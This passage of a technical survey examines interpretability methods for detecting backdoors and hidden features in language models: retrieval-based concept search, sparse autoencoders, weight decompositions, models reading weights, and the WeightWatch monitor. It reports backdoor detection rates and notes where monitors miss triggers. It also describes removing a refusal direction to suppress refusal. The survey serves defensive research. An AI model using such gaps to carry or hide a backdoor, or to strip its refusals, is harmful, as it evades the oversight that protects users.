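
Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, do without the SAE and keep the activations themselves. They ran Gemma-2-9B on about 3,900 documents from the Pile, a public collection of text, and stored some 26 million activations, each with its surrounding text. Their system, HARP, is a language model with tools for searching this database. The language model doesn't see the text behind the activation $a$ it has to explain. To find the main concepts in $a$, it works as follows:

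1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to $a$ and reads the text around them.
2. It looks for a shared theme, such as music.
3. It takes the difference of means between activations with the theme and activations without it, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction $u$ for the theme.
4. It removes that direction from the activation, $a' = a - (a\cdot u)\,u$.
5. It searches again with $a'$. If texts about music no longer come up, it accepts the theme and looks for the next one in what remains.

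Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with an SAE and with an *activation oracle*, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. On summaries of bills in the US Congress and on paragraphs from Wikipedia, HARP's lists of concepts covered more of the important content than the other two tools' lists. They also tested whether each tool could detect a given concept, and whether it could uncover a secret word or an assumption about the user's gender that fine-tuning had planted in a model.

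| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, with only closely related texts as negatives | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Guessing a secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Guessing the assumed gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

HARP did well on the congressional bills only after a small set of legal documents, none of them from the test, was added to its database. The original database had so few legal texts that none of the nearest activations captured what the bills were about. So HARP also needs data that resemble the activation it has to explain, but adding documents to a database is much easier than retraining an SAE.

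Balasubramanian and Feizi regard SAEs and activation oracles as compressed databases, and suggest that these tools don't yet extract insights beyond their training data. The results on concept detection and gender don't fully support this, because neither depends on searching such a database. To detect concepts, HARP wrote pairs of sentences with and without the concept, ran Gemma on them and took the difference of means. It used the same procedure for gender. This makes a labelled probe whose labels come from a language model, and AxBench had already shown that labelled probes detect concepts better than unlabelled SAEs.

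Guessing secret words is a better test, because HARP made a single search for that task and read off the theme. It came close to the oracle, so simple retrieval is enough for most of these secrets. This doesn't show that the oracle works by retrieval, since two tools can give the same answer for different reasons, and the oracle still scored seven percentage points higher.

HARP's database also differs from the data the other tools trained on. If HARP beats an SAE, the SAE may have used its data poorly, or its latents may have had poor descriptions. Neither explanation would show whether the SAE can go beyond its data. The secret words were also ordinary ones, such as "moon" and "gold", which any large collection of text contains. Balasubramanian and Feizi themselves ask for benchmarks that retrieval can't solve. A fairer test would keep a concept out of both the database and the tools' training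 data, then check which tools could still recognise it.

### Missing latents and missing information

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, ran part of that test on an SAE. They used photographs from ten categories, which the image model DINOv3 had converted to lists of numbers, and left one category, the tench (a fish), out of the SAE's training data. A linear classifier trained with labels on DINOv3's original numbers could still identify the tench almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.998. The SAE had no examples to learn a tench latent from, but certain combinations of its latents were active together mainly on photographs of tench. The best combination reached an F1 of 0.897 with a TopK SAE and 0.752 with a standard one.

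So the SAE lost some of the information about the tench, but kept much of it without having a latent for the fish. But finding the right combination of latents took labelled photographs of tench. Someone who didn't know that a category was missing would have seen only familiar latents firing together.

Language models may combine features in the same way. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Some of the missing London boroughs could be represented this way.

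Anything the latents can't express ends up in the reconstruction error, so a large error might indicate a missing feature. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that unfamiliar inputs need more latents than familiar ones and often leave larger errors. An auditor could watch for both signs without labels. But the error wouldn't reveal what the missing feature was, and the loss of a minor feature might not increase the error enough to be noticed.

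Whether an existing latent responds to an unfamiliar kind of input depends mostly on how the model represents that input. The latent can fire if the representation lies partly along directions the model already uses for familiar inputs. The Golden Gate Bridge latent also fired on photographs because Claude had already learned to represent images of the bridge and text about it similarly. A search through stored text activations would therefore probably have found the bridge too.

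Fine-tuning can also give old features new uses. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on base models reading web text, then applied them to those models' chat versions in conversations. The reconstructions were only about 7–9% worse. In Gemma-2-2B, latents that hardly responded to harmful requests in the base model responded to them in the chat model.

Galichin and colleagues used the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true one, so it captured about a quarter of the true direction's squared length. Yet removing it from the activations suppressed refusal about as well as removing the true direction. Like the web-text SAE for Qwen, these SAEs had no single good latent for refusal, but enough of the refusal direction was spread across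 general latents to control the behaviour.

A backdoor might similarly rely on features the model already had. If a trigger makes the model treat a harmful request as harmless, existing latents for harmless requests could activate when someone uses it. But if fine-tuning has created a new direction for the trigger, there may be no general latent that responds. Zhong and Raghunathan tried a direction meant to capture unusual behaviour in general. They found it by comparing the model's activations when they asked for something it usually says and for something it usually doesn't. The direction distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones but didn't cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Even a direction that separated them would have nothing to detect until someone used the trigger.

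## Can features be read from the weights without running the model?

Even if no available input activates a feature, the training that created it left a trace in the weights. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ turns an activation $x$ into $y = Wx$. In plain gradient descent, each training example changes the matrix by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,x^\top$$

where $L$ is the loss on that example and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This change affects only activations that point at least partly along $x$. So if a trigger produced an unusual activation during training, $W$ now contains a term that responds to that activation.

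However, $W$ is the sum of such terms from every training example, plus its random initial values, and an analyst sees only the total. Some methods try to separate this sum into parts without using any inputs. Others study the weights but must also run the model on data to work out which parts belong together.

### Reading directions as words

The standard way to take a matrix apart is the *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which writes it as a sum of simple terms:

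$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each term takes the input's component along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. The $v_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $u_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are ordered from largest to smallest, so the first terms have the greatest potential effect. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples any vector along (1, 1) and leaves any vector along (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1.

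This yields directions without names. Dar, Geva and colleagues proposed a way to name them in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022). In its last step, GPT-2 takes the dot product of the final activation with each token's embedding $e_t$ to get a score for that token. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a vector $v$ that any layer adds to it also changes the score of token $t$ by roughly

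$$v \cdot e_t$$

provided that later layers leave the vector alone. Suppose a tiny model has the embeddings (1, 0) for "dog", (0.9, 0.4) for "puppy" and (−0.2, 1) for "tax". The vector (2, 0.5) then adds 2 to the scores of "dog" and "puppy" but only 0.1 to that of "tax", so an analyst might guess that it's about dogs.

The same idea works for attention heads, the parts of each layer that copy information from one token's position to another's. If $W_{VO}$ is the matrix that determines what a head writes, then

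$$e_t \cdot (W_{VO}\, e_s)$$

measures how strongly the head promotes token $t$ when it attends to token $s$. In GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters, Dar and colleagues found heads whose top pairs concerned gender, geography or spelling. They also looked at the model's *MLPs*, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Each MLP neuron reads along one direction and writes along another, and they showed neurons for which both directions pointed to months, bodily organs or the media. But they drew these examples from the roughly 5% of neurons whose two lists of top tokens overlapped noticeably, so most neurons may be much harder to read.

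Later in 2022, two other researchers applied the projection to the singular directions of GPT-2 medium instead of its neurons and found much clearer themes. In one late attention head, successive directions corresponded to words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In another, opposite ends of a single direction corresponded to fire and ice. The researchers spent about six hours labelling 960 directions from the MLPs by hand, counting a direction as interpretable if at least 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme. Most of the leading directions in the later layers met this threshold, while random matrices produced no themes.

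In the first five or so layers, though, most directions had no recognisable theme. Early layers mainly produce input for later layers, and that input need not resemble words. The projection also ignores everything later layers do to the vector. A direction that means "this request should count as harmless" might have no tokens that reveal its meaning.

A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has at most 1,024 singular directions, so SVD, like principal component analysis, can't separate a larger number of features in superposition. If two singular values are equal, rotating both pairs of directions by the same angle gives the same matrix, as with formality and optimism earlier. If they are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can mix the directions thoroughly.

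### Checking what a head would do

A list of top tokens can look convincing without describing what the model does. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, compared readings of this kind with the behaviour of running models. They computed the table of scores for every pair of tokens and asked how well it matched a known relation $R$, such as country to capital. Given a list $D_R$ of correct pairs, the head's score is

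$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbf{1}\big[\,t \text{ is among the top } k \text{ tokens for } s\,\big]$$

If a head ranks the right capital among its top tokens for 30 out of 100 countries, it scores 0.3. Elhelo and Geva counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored above 0.15. They tested 20 relations on six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

They then ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted. In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores from the weights correlated with those from the runs at 0.85 for capitals and 0.91 for past tenses, but only about 0.45 for the location of a work. For a word's last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could also attend to the rest of the prompt.

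Removing heads gave stronger evidence. One model named the capital correctly 97% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 0% when Elhelo and Geva removed the heads with the highest scores for that relation, but only to 95% when they removed random heads. Performance on other tasks hardly changed. Removing the heads for comparative adjectives had a less specific effect, lowering accuracy on the other tasks from 92% to 63%.

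This analysis needs no prompts, but the list of countries and capitals is a set of labels. To avoid using labels, Elhelo and Geva found the tokens whose embeddings each head amplifies most and had GPT-4o describe what the head does to them. GPT-4o found a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, including one that maps a period of time to the next longer one, such as day to month.

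An auditor who reads heads this way could find a suspicious response to a single token. But if the trigger is a phrase of four ordinary words, no row of the table corresponds to it. The model has to combine the words first, and it may do much of this in the MLPs.

### Layers that come apart exactly

MLPs are hard to analyze from their weights alone because they pass each neuron's value through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, so the effect of one input direction depends on what else is active. Without that function, an analyst could multiply the MLP's two matrices together and decompose the result.

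Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid the problem by changing the network. In a *bilinear* layer, each neuron multiplies two linear readings of the input, $(a\cdot x)(b\cdot x)$, and applies no other function. The layer's output along any chosen direction then has the form $x^\top Q x$ for some symmetric matrix $Q$, and linear algebra splits it exactly into

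$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2$$

where the *eigenvectors* $q_i$ are at right angles to one another. Unlike the products of readings inside the neurons, these terms don't interact, so an analyst can study them one at a time.

Othello provides a small example. A disc's colour is $m\cdot p$, where $m$ records whose disc it is and $p$ records whose turn it is. A single bilinear neuron could compute this, and its decomposition would be

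$$m\,p = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{m+p}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{m-p}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$$

The positive term is active when $m$ and $p$ have the same sign, which makes the disc black, and the negative term is active when their signs differ. An analyst could read the rule from the weights without playing a game.

Pearce and colleagues tried the method on a puzzle from an interpretability competition. A network had learned to answer "true" if a picture of a handwritten digit resembled either a secret target image or its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found that its weights had one large eigenvalue. The matching eigenvector $q$, displayed as a picture, revealed the target. The negative also counted because $(q\cdot x)^2$ is large whether the image $x$ matches $q$ or its opposite.

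This is one of the few cases where someone recovered a hidden rule from weights alone. But the method doesn't work on the competition's original network, which wasn't bilinear. The bilinear network had only one such layer, and its inputs were pixels, so the eigenvectors were easy to view as images. Stacking two bilinear layers gives products of four readings, which eigenvectors no longer separate. In a language model, Pearce and colleagues found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not", but they used sparse autoencoder features as the layer's inputs and outputs, and those features are learned from activations.

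Developers could replace the layers in most current language models with bilinear layers and lose little performance, but this doesn't help an auditor with an existing model. Neither does training transformers with mostly zero weights. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* examines whether single weights in such transformers keep the same role across all the training data.

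### Parameter decomposition and its need for data

Another approach leaves the network as it is and uses data to decide how to split its weights. The most developed version is *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), which the interpretability company Goodfire published in April 2026. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

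$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each *subcomponent* $u_c v_c^\top$ reads along one direction and writes along another, like a term in an SVD. But the directions needn't be at right angles, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out.

Many sums of this kind give the same matrix. VPD looks for one with four properties:

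- *Parameter faithfulness*: the parts add up to the original weights. $\Delta$ guarantees this, and a penalty keeps $\Delta$ small.
- *Minimality*: on any given input, the model needs as few subcomponents as possible.
- *Mechanistic faithfulness*: the model's output stays the same when someone removes any combination of the subcomponents it doesn't need.
- *Simplicity*: each subcomponent does one small job. Limiting each one to a single pair of directions helps, and so does a penalty on subcomponents that matter too often.

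To measure how much the model needs each subcomponent on a given input, a second network takes the model's activations and assigns each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 is left unchanged, while one with importance 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. Training penalises any resulting change in the model's output.

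VPD chooses some of the $m_c$ at random and others *adversarially*, adjusting them step by step to damage the output as much as possible. The adversarial choice helps because two subcomponents can cancel out. If one adds 5 to a token's score and the other subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removed them together would make both look unimportant. An adversarial test would remove only one, which changes the score. It also rules out a decomposition that memorises the data by giving every text its own component, because switching on the components for other texts would ruin the output.

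Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 were ever important, and 205 were important for an average token. Many had clear roles. One in the second attention layer responded to "it", and several responded to the first character of an emoticon. By changing the output direction of one of these, the researchers made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. A conventional fine-tuning method did this with fewer side effects than the edit when it had 947 examples, but with only ten examples it lost that advantage when side effects were measured across the whole dataset.

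The decomposition also showed a weakness of reading attention heads one at a time. Two subcomponents produced most of the attention to recent tokens, and both were spread over several heads, so a head-by-head table would have split up this mechanism.

The decomposition is an incomplete account of the model. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversary could also still change the outputs a lot if it ran for long enough. The KL divergence between the original and altered outputs, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, because an adversary can always exploit small amounts of noise in unused parts, but they don't know how much robustness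 is enough.

For untriggered features, the important point is that both the importances and the penalties for changing the output come from running the model on data. Suppose a backdoor adds a term $u_k w_k^\top$ to a matrix, and $w_k\cdot x = 0$ on all the data. Let $u_1v_1^\top$ be the subcomponent for emoticons. Then these two descriptions have the same sum:

$$u_1v_1^\top + u_kw_k^\top \;=\; u_1(v_1+w_k)^\top + (u_k-u_1)\,w_k^\top$$

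The left side keeps the backdoor separate, while the right side attaches part of it to the emoticon subcomponent and leaves the rest in another subcomponent. Both sides give the same output on every available input, for any values of the $m_c$, because each term containing $w_k\cdot x$ is zero. VPD therefore does not favor the correct description.

The backdoor is still somewhere in the decomposition, because the parts have to add up to the original weights. An auditor could search the remainder $\Delta$ and the roughly 29,000 subcomponents that were hardly ever important in the 67-million-parameter model. But the auditor would have no examples of those subcomponents in use, and nothing to show which pieces belong together.

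A method from September 2026 gives up even that guarantee in order to work on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone can't show which components a model actually uses, so they tie each component to a feature in the activations. Their method, ASPD, trains something like a sparse autoencoder whose latents also act as switches. When latent $c$ is on, component $c$ reads the input and writes its contribution:

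$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c(x)\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c$$

Training makes $\hat y$ match the matrix's true output on the data, which is much easier than tracing every change through to the model's final prediction. ASPD was tested on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. In a test of how coherent the components were, a language model saw four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. On Gemma, it succeeded 62% of the time for ASPD and 20% for VPD, the same rate as guessing.

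ASPD dropped VPD's requirement that the components add up to the original matrix, because it didn't reliably help when tested. ASPD's components can therefore omit a mechanism that the model never uses on the data. This is reasonable for understanding a model's ordinary behaviour, but it is a problem when looking for a backdoor.

### Asking a language model to read the numbers

In November 2026, researchers at MIT printed the weights of small networks as text and asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, what the networks did. According to the results listed in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Astra identified the training language of three small text models even without their embeddings. It failed in all four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two larger language models was sycophantic, or inclined to flatter users, but it got all three pairs right when it had a tool for inspecting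 attention.

Within weeks, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated several of the experiments. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both correctly named the game that each of four networks played, in all three attempts, and did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But each input to these networks stood for one kind of object on one square of a grid, so simply plotting the size of the first layer's weights produced a map on which a person could spot the paddle in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man.

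On new games, Astra mostly recovered the map but missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the holes but incorrectly inferred that the player caught moles by stepping on them. In a game where a spaceship fired at a falling asteroid, it did not identify the ship as the source of the bullets.

The same team then tested Astra on a task an auditor would care about. They gave it the weights of two models, told it that one was poisoned or malicious, and asked which, and Astra couldn't run any code to find out.

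| What Astra had to identify | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Language model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run scams | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32, and 17 of 32 with more reasoning |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. Someone guessing by coin flip would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time, but at least 23 out of 32 only about 1% of the time. So Astra probably detected something in the malicious adapters, but there's no sign that it could detect backdoored ones.

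Astra never found a trigger or correctly described what a poisoned model did. The poisoned language models, which had 190 million parameters, produced gibberish after a certain keyword. In the model poisoned throughout training, Astra noticed that some very rare tokens had trained embeddings, whereas in the clean model their embeddings still looked random. It concluded that these tokens were the trigger, but their embeddings had probably changed because the tokens appeared in the gibberish.

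In Ahmed's *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), the model also typically failed by misinterpreting a correct observation. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, mostly once each, without naming the datasets. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures of vehicles and animals, Claude named the dataset and found that the final layer's weights separated the vehicles from the animals. Ahmed then changed the order of the network's outputs. Claude still found the group of four outputs for vehicles, but it named the outputs as if they were in CIFAR-10's usual order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong.

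Claude also mistook a satellite image classifier for an animal classifier. It correctly linked a greenness feature to one of the outputs, but called that output "frog" when the true label was "trees". Claude found the structure in the weights but took the names from its knowledge of popular datasets. Backdoors are unlikely to have counterparts in those datasets, so this knowledge may not help to name them.

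These limits arise partly because ordinary training spreads a computation over nearly all of a network's weights. By contrast, when Astra itself wrote a network for Breakout, it used only 815 of the 20,486 available weights, and made some so large that the units they fed acted like on/off switches. Two language models could translate that network back into a program without running it, and the program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions that Goworek and colleagues tested.

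*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457. Training language models specifically to read weights may help. *Weight Oracles* (2026) does this in stages, from multiplying a small matrix by a vector up to simulating small transformers. Ahmed reports that the best models were up to 99% accurate at the simulation when code handled some of the steps. But simulating a network still requires an input, so these models wouldn't reveal which input to try.

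### Telling used directions from unused ones

A model's weights must contain every behaviour it has learned, but they also determine its response to every input it wasn't trained on, and most of those responses are accidental. An analyst without inputs first has to distinguish what the model learned from what was in the weights before training.

Reading features from the weights is sometimes easy. In the game networks, a square that was always empty during training sent no signal, so its weights kept their small starting values. An early Whac-A-Mole network used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. The rare tokens in the poisoned language model stood out for the same reason. Both examples involve the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known input.

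Deeper in a network, analysts can compare the singular values of a weight matrix with those of a random matrix. For a large $n \times n$ matrix whose entries are random with variance $1/n$, the singular values lie between 0 and about 2. A learned term with a strength of 5 would stand out, but one with a strength of 0.5 would fall within the random range. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) made this comparison for BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. Some types of matrix differed greatly from random ones, while others remained close to their starting state.

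Surprisingly, *Small Singular Values Matter* found clear departures from randomness among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. An analyst who keeps only the top directions, as is usual with SVD, may therefore discard things the model learned. Where the weights departed from randomness, the singular directions also overlapped considerably with the directions along which activations vary.

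That suggests a way to search for backdoors using ordinary text, without the trigger. If ordinary activations use most learned directions, a learned direction that they don't use would be suspicious. But a direction for a harmless skill, such as translating Welsh, would look the same if the text didn't call for that skill. And a trigger made of common words might need only an unusual combination of existing directions, not a new one.

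Strength isn't a reliable guide either, because a backdoor has to stand out from everything else the model has learned, as well as from random noise. This may be why Zhong and Raghunathan's analysis of fine-tuned weights alone worked on only some models. Subtracting the base model's weights would remove most of what the backdoor has to stand out from.

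## Does comparing a fine-tuned model with its original show what was added?

Fine-tuning usually changes a model far less than its original training did. The two versions share most of their grammar, facts and skills, so subtracting one set of weights from the other cancels nearly all of that and leaves much less to search. The subtraction also cancels any backdoor that was already in the base model, so an analyst has to trust the base model or audit it separately.

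### A worked subtraction

Suppose fine-tuning slightly changes a 2 × 2 weight matrix:

$$W_{\text{base}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{post}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.24 & 0.32 \\ -0.18 & 0.76 \end{pmatrix}$$

The SVD of $W_{\text{post}}$ mostly returns the base matrix again, with strengths of about 3.26 and 0.77. But the difference is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.24 & 0.32 \\ -0.18 & -0.24 \end{pmatrix} = 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

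Both rows of the difference are multiples of (0.6, 0.8), so its SVD has only one term. Fine-tuning added a component that reads along (0.6, 0.8) and writes along (0.8, −0.6) with strength 0.5. Both directions that $W_{\text{post}}$ reads along are more than 40 degrees from (0.6, 0.8), so an analyst without the base matrix would have missed this component. Neither calculation uses any input.

Zhong and Raghunathan prove that, in an idealised case, the difference between the fine-tuned and original matrices has exactly one term. If gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a matrix to fit a single fixed activation $v$, each step adds a term that depends only on the input's component along $v$, so the steps sum to a single term of the same form.

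Real fine-tuning uses many examples, and the activations they produce shift as the earlier layers change. The difference then has many terms, and because SVD produces only perpendicular directions, a single direction can mix several things the model learned. Even in the simplest case, $v$ is a pattern of activations, so someone would still have to work out which words produce it.

### Watching the directions that changed most

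Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitor called WeightWatch on this idea. In each layer, it takes the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one from the attention block and one from the MLP, and subtracts the base model's version of each. From each difference, it keeps the 20 output directions with the largest singular values. It ignores the last three layers for numerical reasons, so a 32-layer model gives 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions.

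The next step needs inputs, but everyday conversations are enough. WeightWatch runs the fine-tuned model on them and measures the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest values, separately for the user's text and the model's. If a value in a later conversation falls outside its range by more than a small tolerance, WeightWatch raises an alarm and widens the range to include the new value.

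This rule limits false alarms. After $n-1$ ordinary conversations, the next one has a chance of $1/n$ of setting a new minimum in a given range and the same chance of setting a new maximum. With $t$ ranges, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

For 2,320 ranges and 45,000 conversations, this comes to about 10%. The measured rate was below 1% in every backdoor test, presumably because an unusual conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

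Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, all of which complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

| Training method and trigger | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, any one of three words | 27% | 67% |
| LoRA, four other kinds of trigger | 97–100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning, one word or two words together | 100% | 100% |
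| Full fine-tuning, either of two words | 93% | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% |

In the weakest case, two of the three trigger words were "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan think ordinary conversations containing these words had already widened the normal ranges. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a replication with made-up trigger words, the method still flagged only 53% of prompts before the reply and 70% by the end of it.

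An earlier version of the paper reported much lower detection rates for full fine-tuning, as low as 38% before the reply and 56% by the end of it. The improvement came from retraining the backdoored models, whose replies had been incoherent, not from a better monitor. So the detection rate depends considerably on how the attacker trains the model.

The full fine-tuning results also include copies of each model saved early in training. The backdoors were fully developed by around step 250, but WeightWatch already flagged every prompt with a single-word trigger at step 100. An alarm therefore doesn't show that a backdoor works. The weights may have begun to respond to the trigger before the behaviour appeared, or the monitor may react to any strange word, such as "FloatWind". Testing the monitor on made-up words that aren't triggers would help distinguish these explanations.

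WeightWatch detects a trigger only when someone uses it. Until then, the operator has 1,160 directions and doesn't know which of them, if any, belongs to a backdoor. If someone uses the trigger while the monitor is still learning the normal ranges, those ranges will include that use. A second use after an ignored alarm could also go undetected, because the range has widened.

Keeping the directions separate matters. A simpler detector measured only how far the fine-tuned model's activation had moved from the base model's. On one of the models with poisoned feedback, it flagged 12% of harmful prompts with the trigger and 72% of those without it. Safety training had also changed the model, and you can't tell that change from the backdoor by distance alone.

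The method also works on some behaviours that have no secret string. Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether WeightWatch could detect questions about subjects that other researchers had trained three models to "unlearn". It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter for one model and 95% of those about harmful content for another, but only 36% of those about hazardous biology and computer security for the third. False alarms on ordinary conversations stayed below 2%.

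Results varied widely when Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights directly, without the base model. They caught every triggered prompt in two of the five models trained on poisoned feedback. In the other three, they caught 45%, 43% and 7% by the end of the reply. The false-alarm rate was about 10%, so 7% is no better than chance. With the base model, they had caught at least 99% in all five, with far fewer false alarms.

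### Auditing ordinary models

OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are ordinary chat models with no known backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan ran each model on a million conversations. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the most extreme readings and used GPT-5.1 to summarise, in at most ten words, what those conversations had in common.

Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. This suggested that Qwen would use emoji more often than the other two. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. About 0.1% of a sample of OLMo's public training data concerned Midjourney.

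The number of directions is a poor guide to how much training data a topic had. Political content made up 2–4% of OLMo's sample, but no direction's summary mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour. The method may also have missed the change, or the summaries may have omitted it. For one Llama direction, the ten extreme conversations included Chinese political essays, programming help and a Japanese nutrition menu, but the ten-word summary mentioned only where the texts had been cut off. As future work, Cao and colleagues propose applying their activation-based decomposition of weights to the changes made by fine-tuning, which might separate such mixtures.

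These audits can find only behaviours that occur in the million conversations, so they can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger never appears there.

### Traces in unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also change activations on text that has nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

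$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big[h_j^{\text{ft}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\big]$$

If each difference is a constant shift plus a part that varies from text to text, averaging mostly cancels the varying part. To read the constant part, the researchers inserted $\bar\delta_j$ into the model during a simple word-repetition task and noted which words it predicted. They also added a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered ordinary questions.

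One of their models came to favor cats from training only on lists of numbers. The words it predicted included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered it with the difference between it and the original model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began with a "cozy cat coffee".

They tested 33 models. Twenty had learned false facts from artificial documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one was the cat-loving model. A GPT-5 agent received the predicted words and some steered answers, and could give five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation differences. The first agent had more trouble with specific details, scoring at least four out of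 five for only 30% of the models.

None of the 33 models had a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A perfectly concealed backdoor would leave the original and fine-tuned models' activations identical on ordinary text, so the average difference would be zero. The method works only if fine-tuning also changes activations on text unrelated to the behaviour it added.

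Minder and colleagues think this happens because the training data all concern one subject, so a model can reduce its loss by always favouring that subject. To check, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta_j$ with the base model's. All three models tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary web text.

If that explanation is right, varied training data should weaken the trace. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents did weaken it considerably, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged more than two points out of five. But one of the three models learned the false facts less well from mixed data, so weaker learning may partly explain its fainter trace. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

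### Features that only one model has

An average difference merges everything that changed into one direction per position. A *crosscoder* tries to keep the changes apart. It is an SAE trained on both models at once, with latents that read the activations $h^A$ of the base model and $h^B$ of the fine-tuned one:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\big(e_i^A\cdot h^A + e_i^B\cdot h^B + b_i\big)$$

Each latent then has two decoder directions, $d_i^A$ for rebuilding $h^A$ and $d_i^B$ for rebuilding $h^B$. Their relative lengths suggest which model uses the latent:

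$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

A value near ½ means that both models use it, and a value near 1 suggests that fine-tuning created it.

This reading proved unreliable. Anthropic researchers, writing in the company's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, counted latents with a ratio above 0.95 or below 0.05 as exclusive to one model. They consistently found almost equal numbers for each model, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts, such as text about chatbots. The base model shouldn't have a similar set of exclusive latents if those in the fine-tuned model showed what fine-tuning had added.

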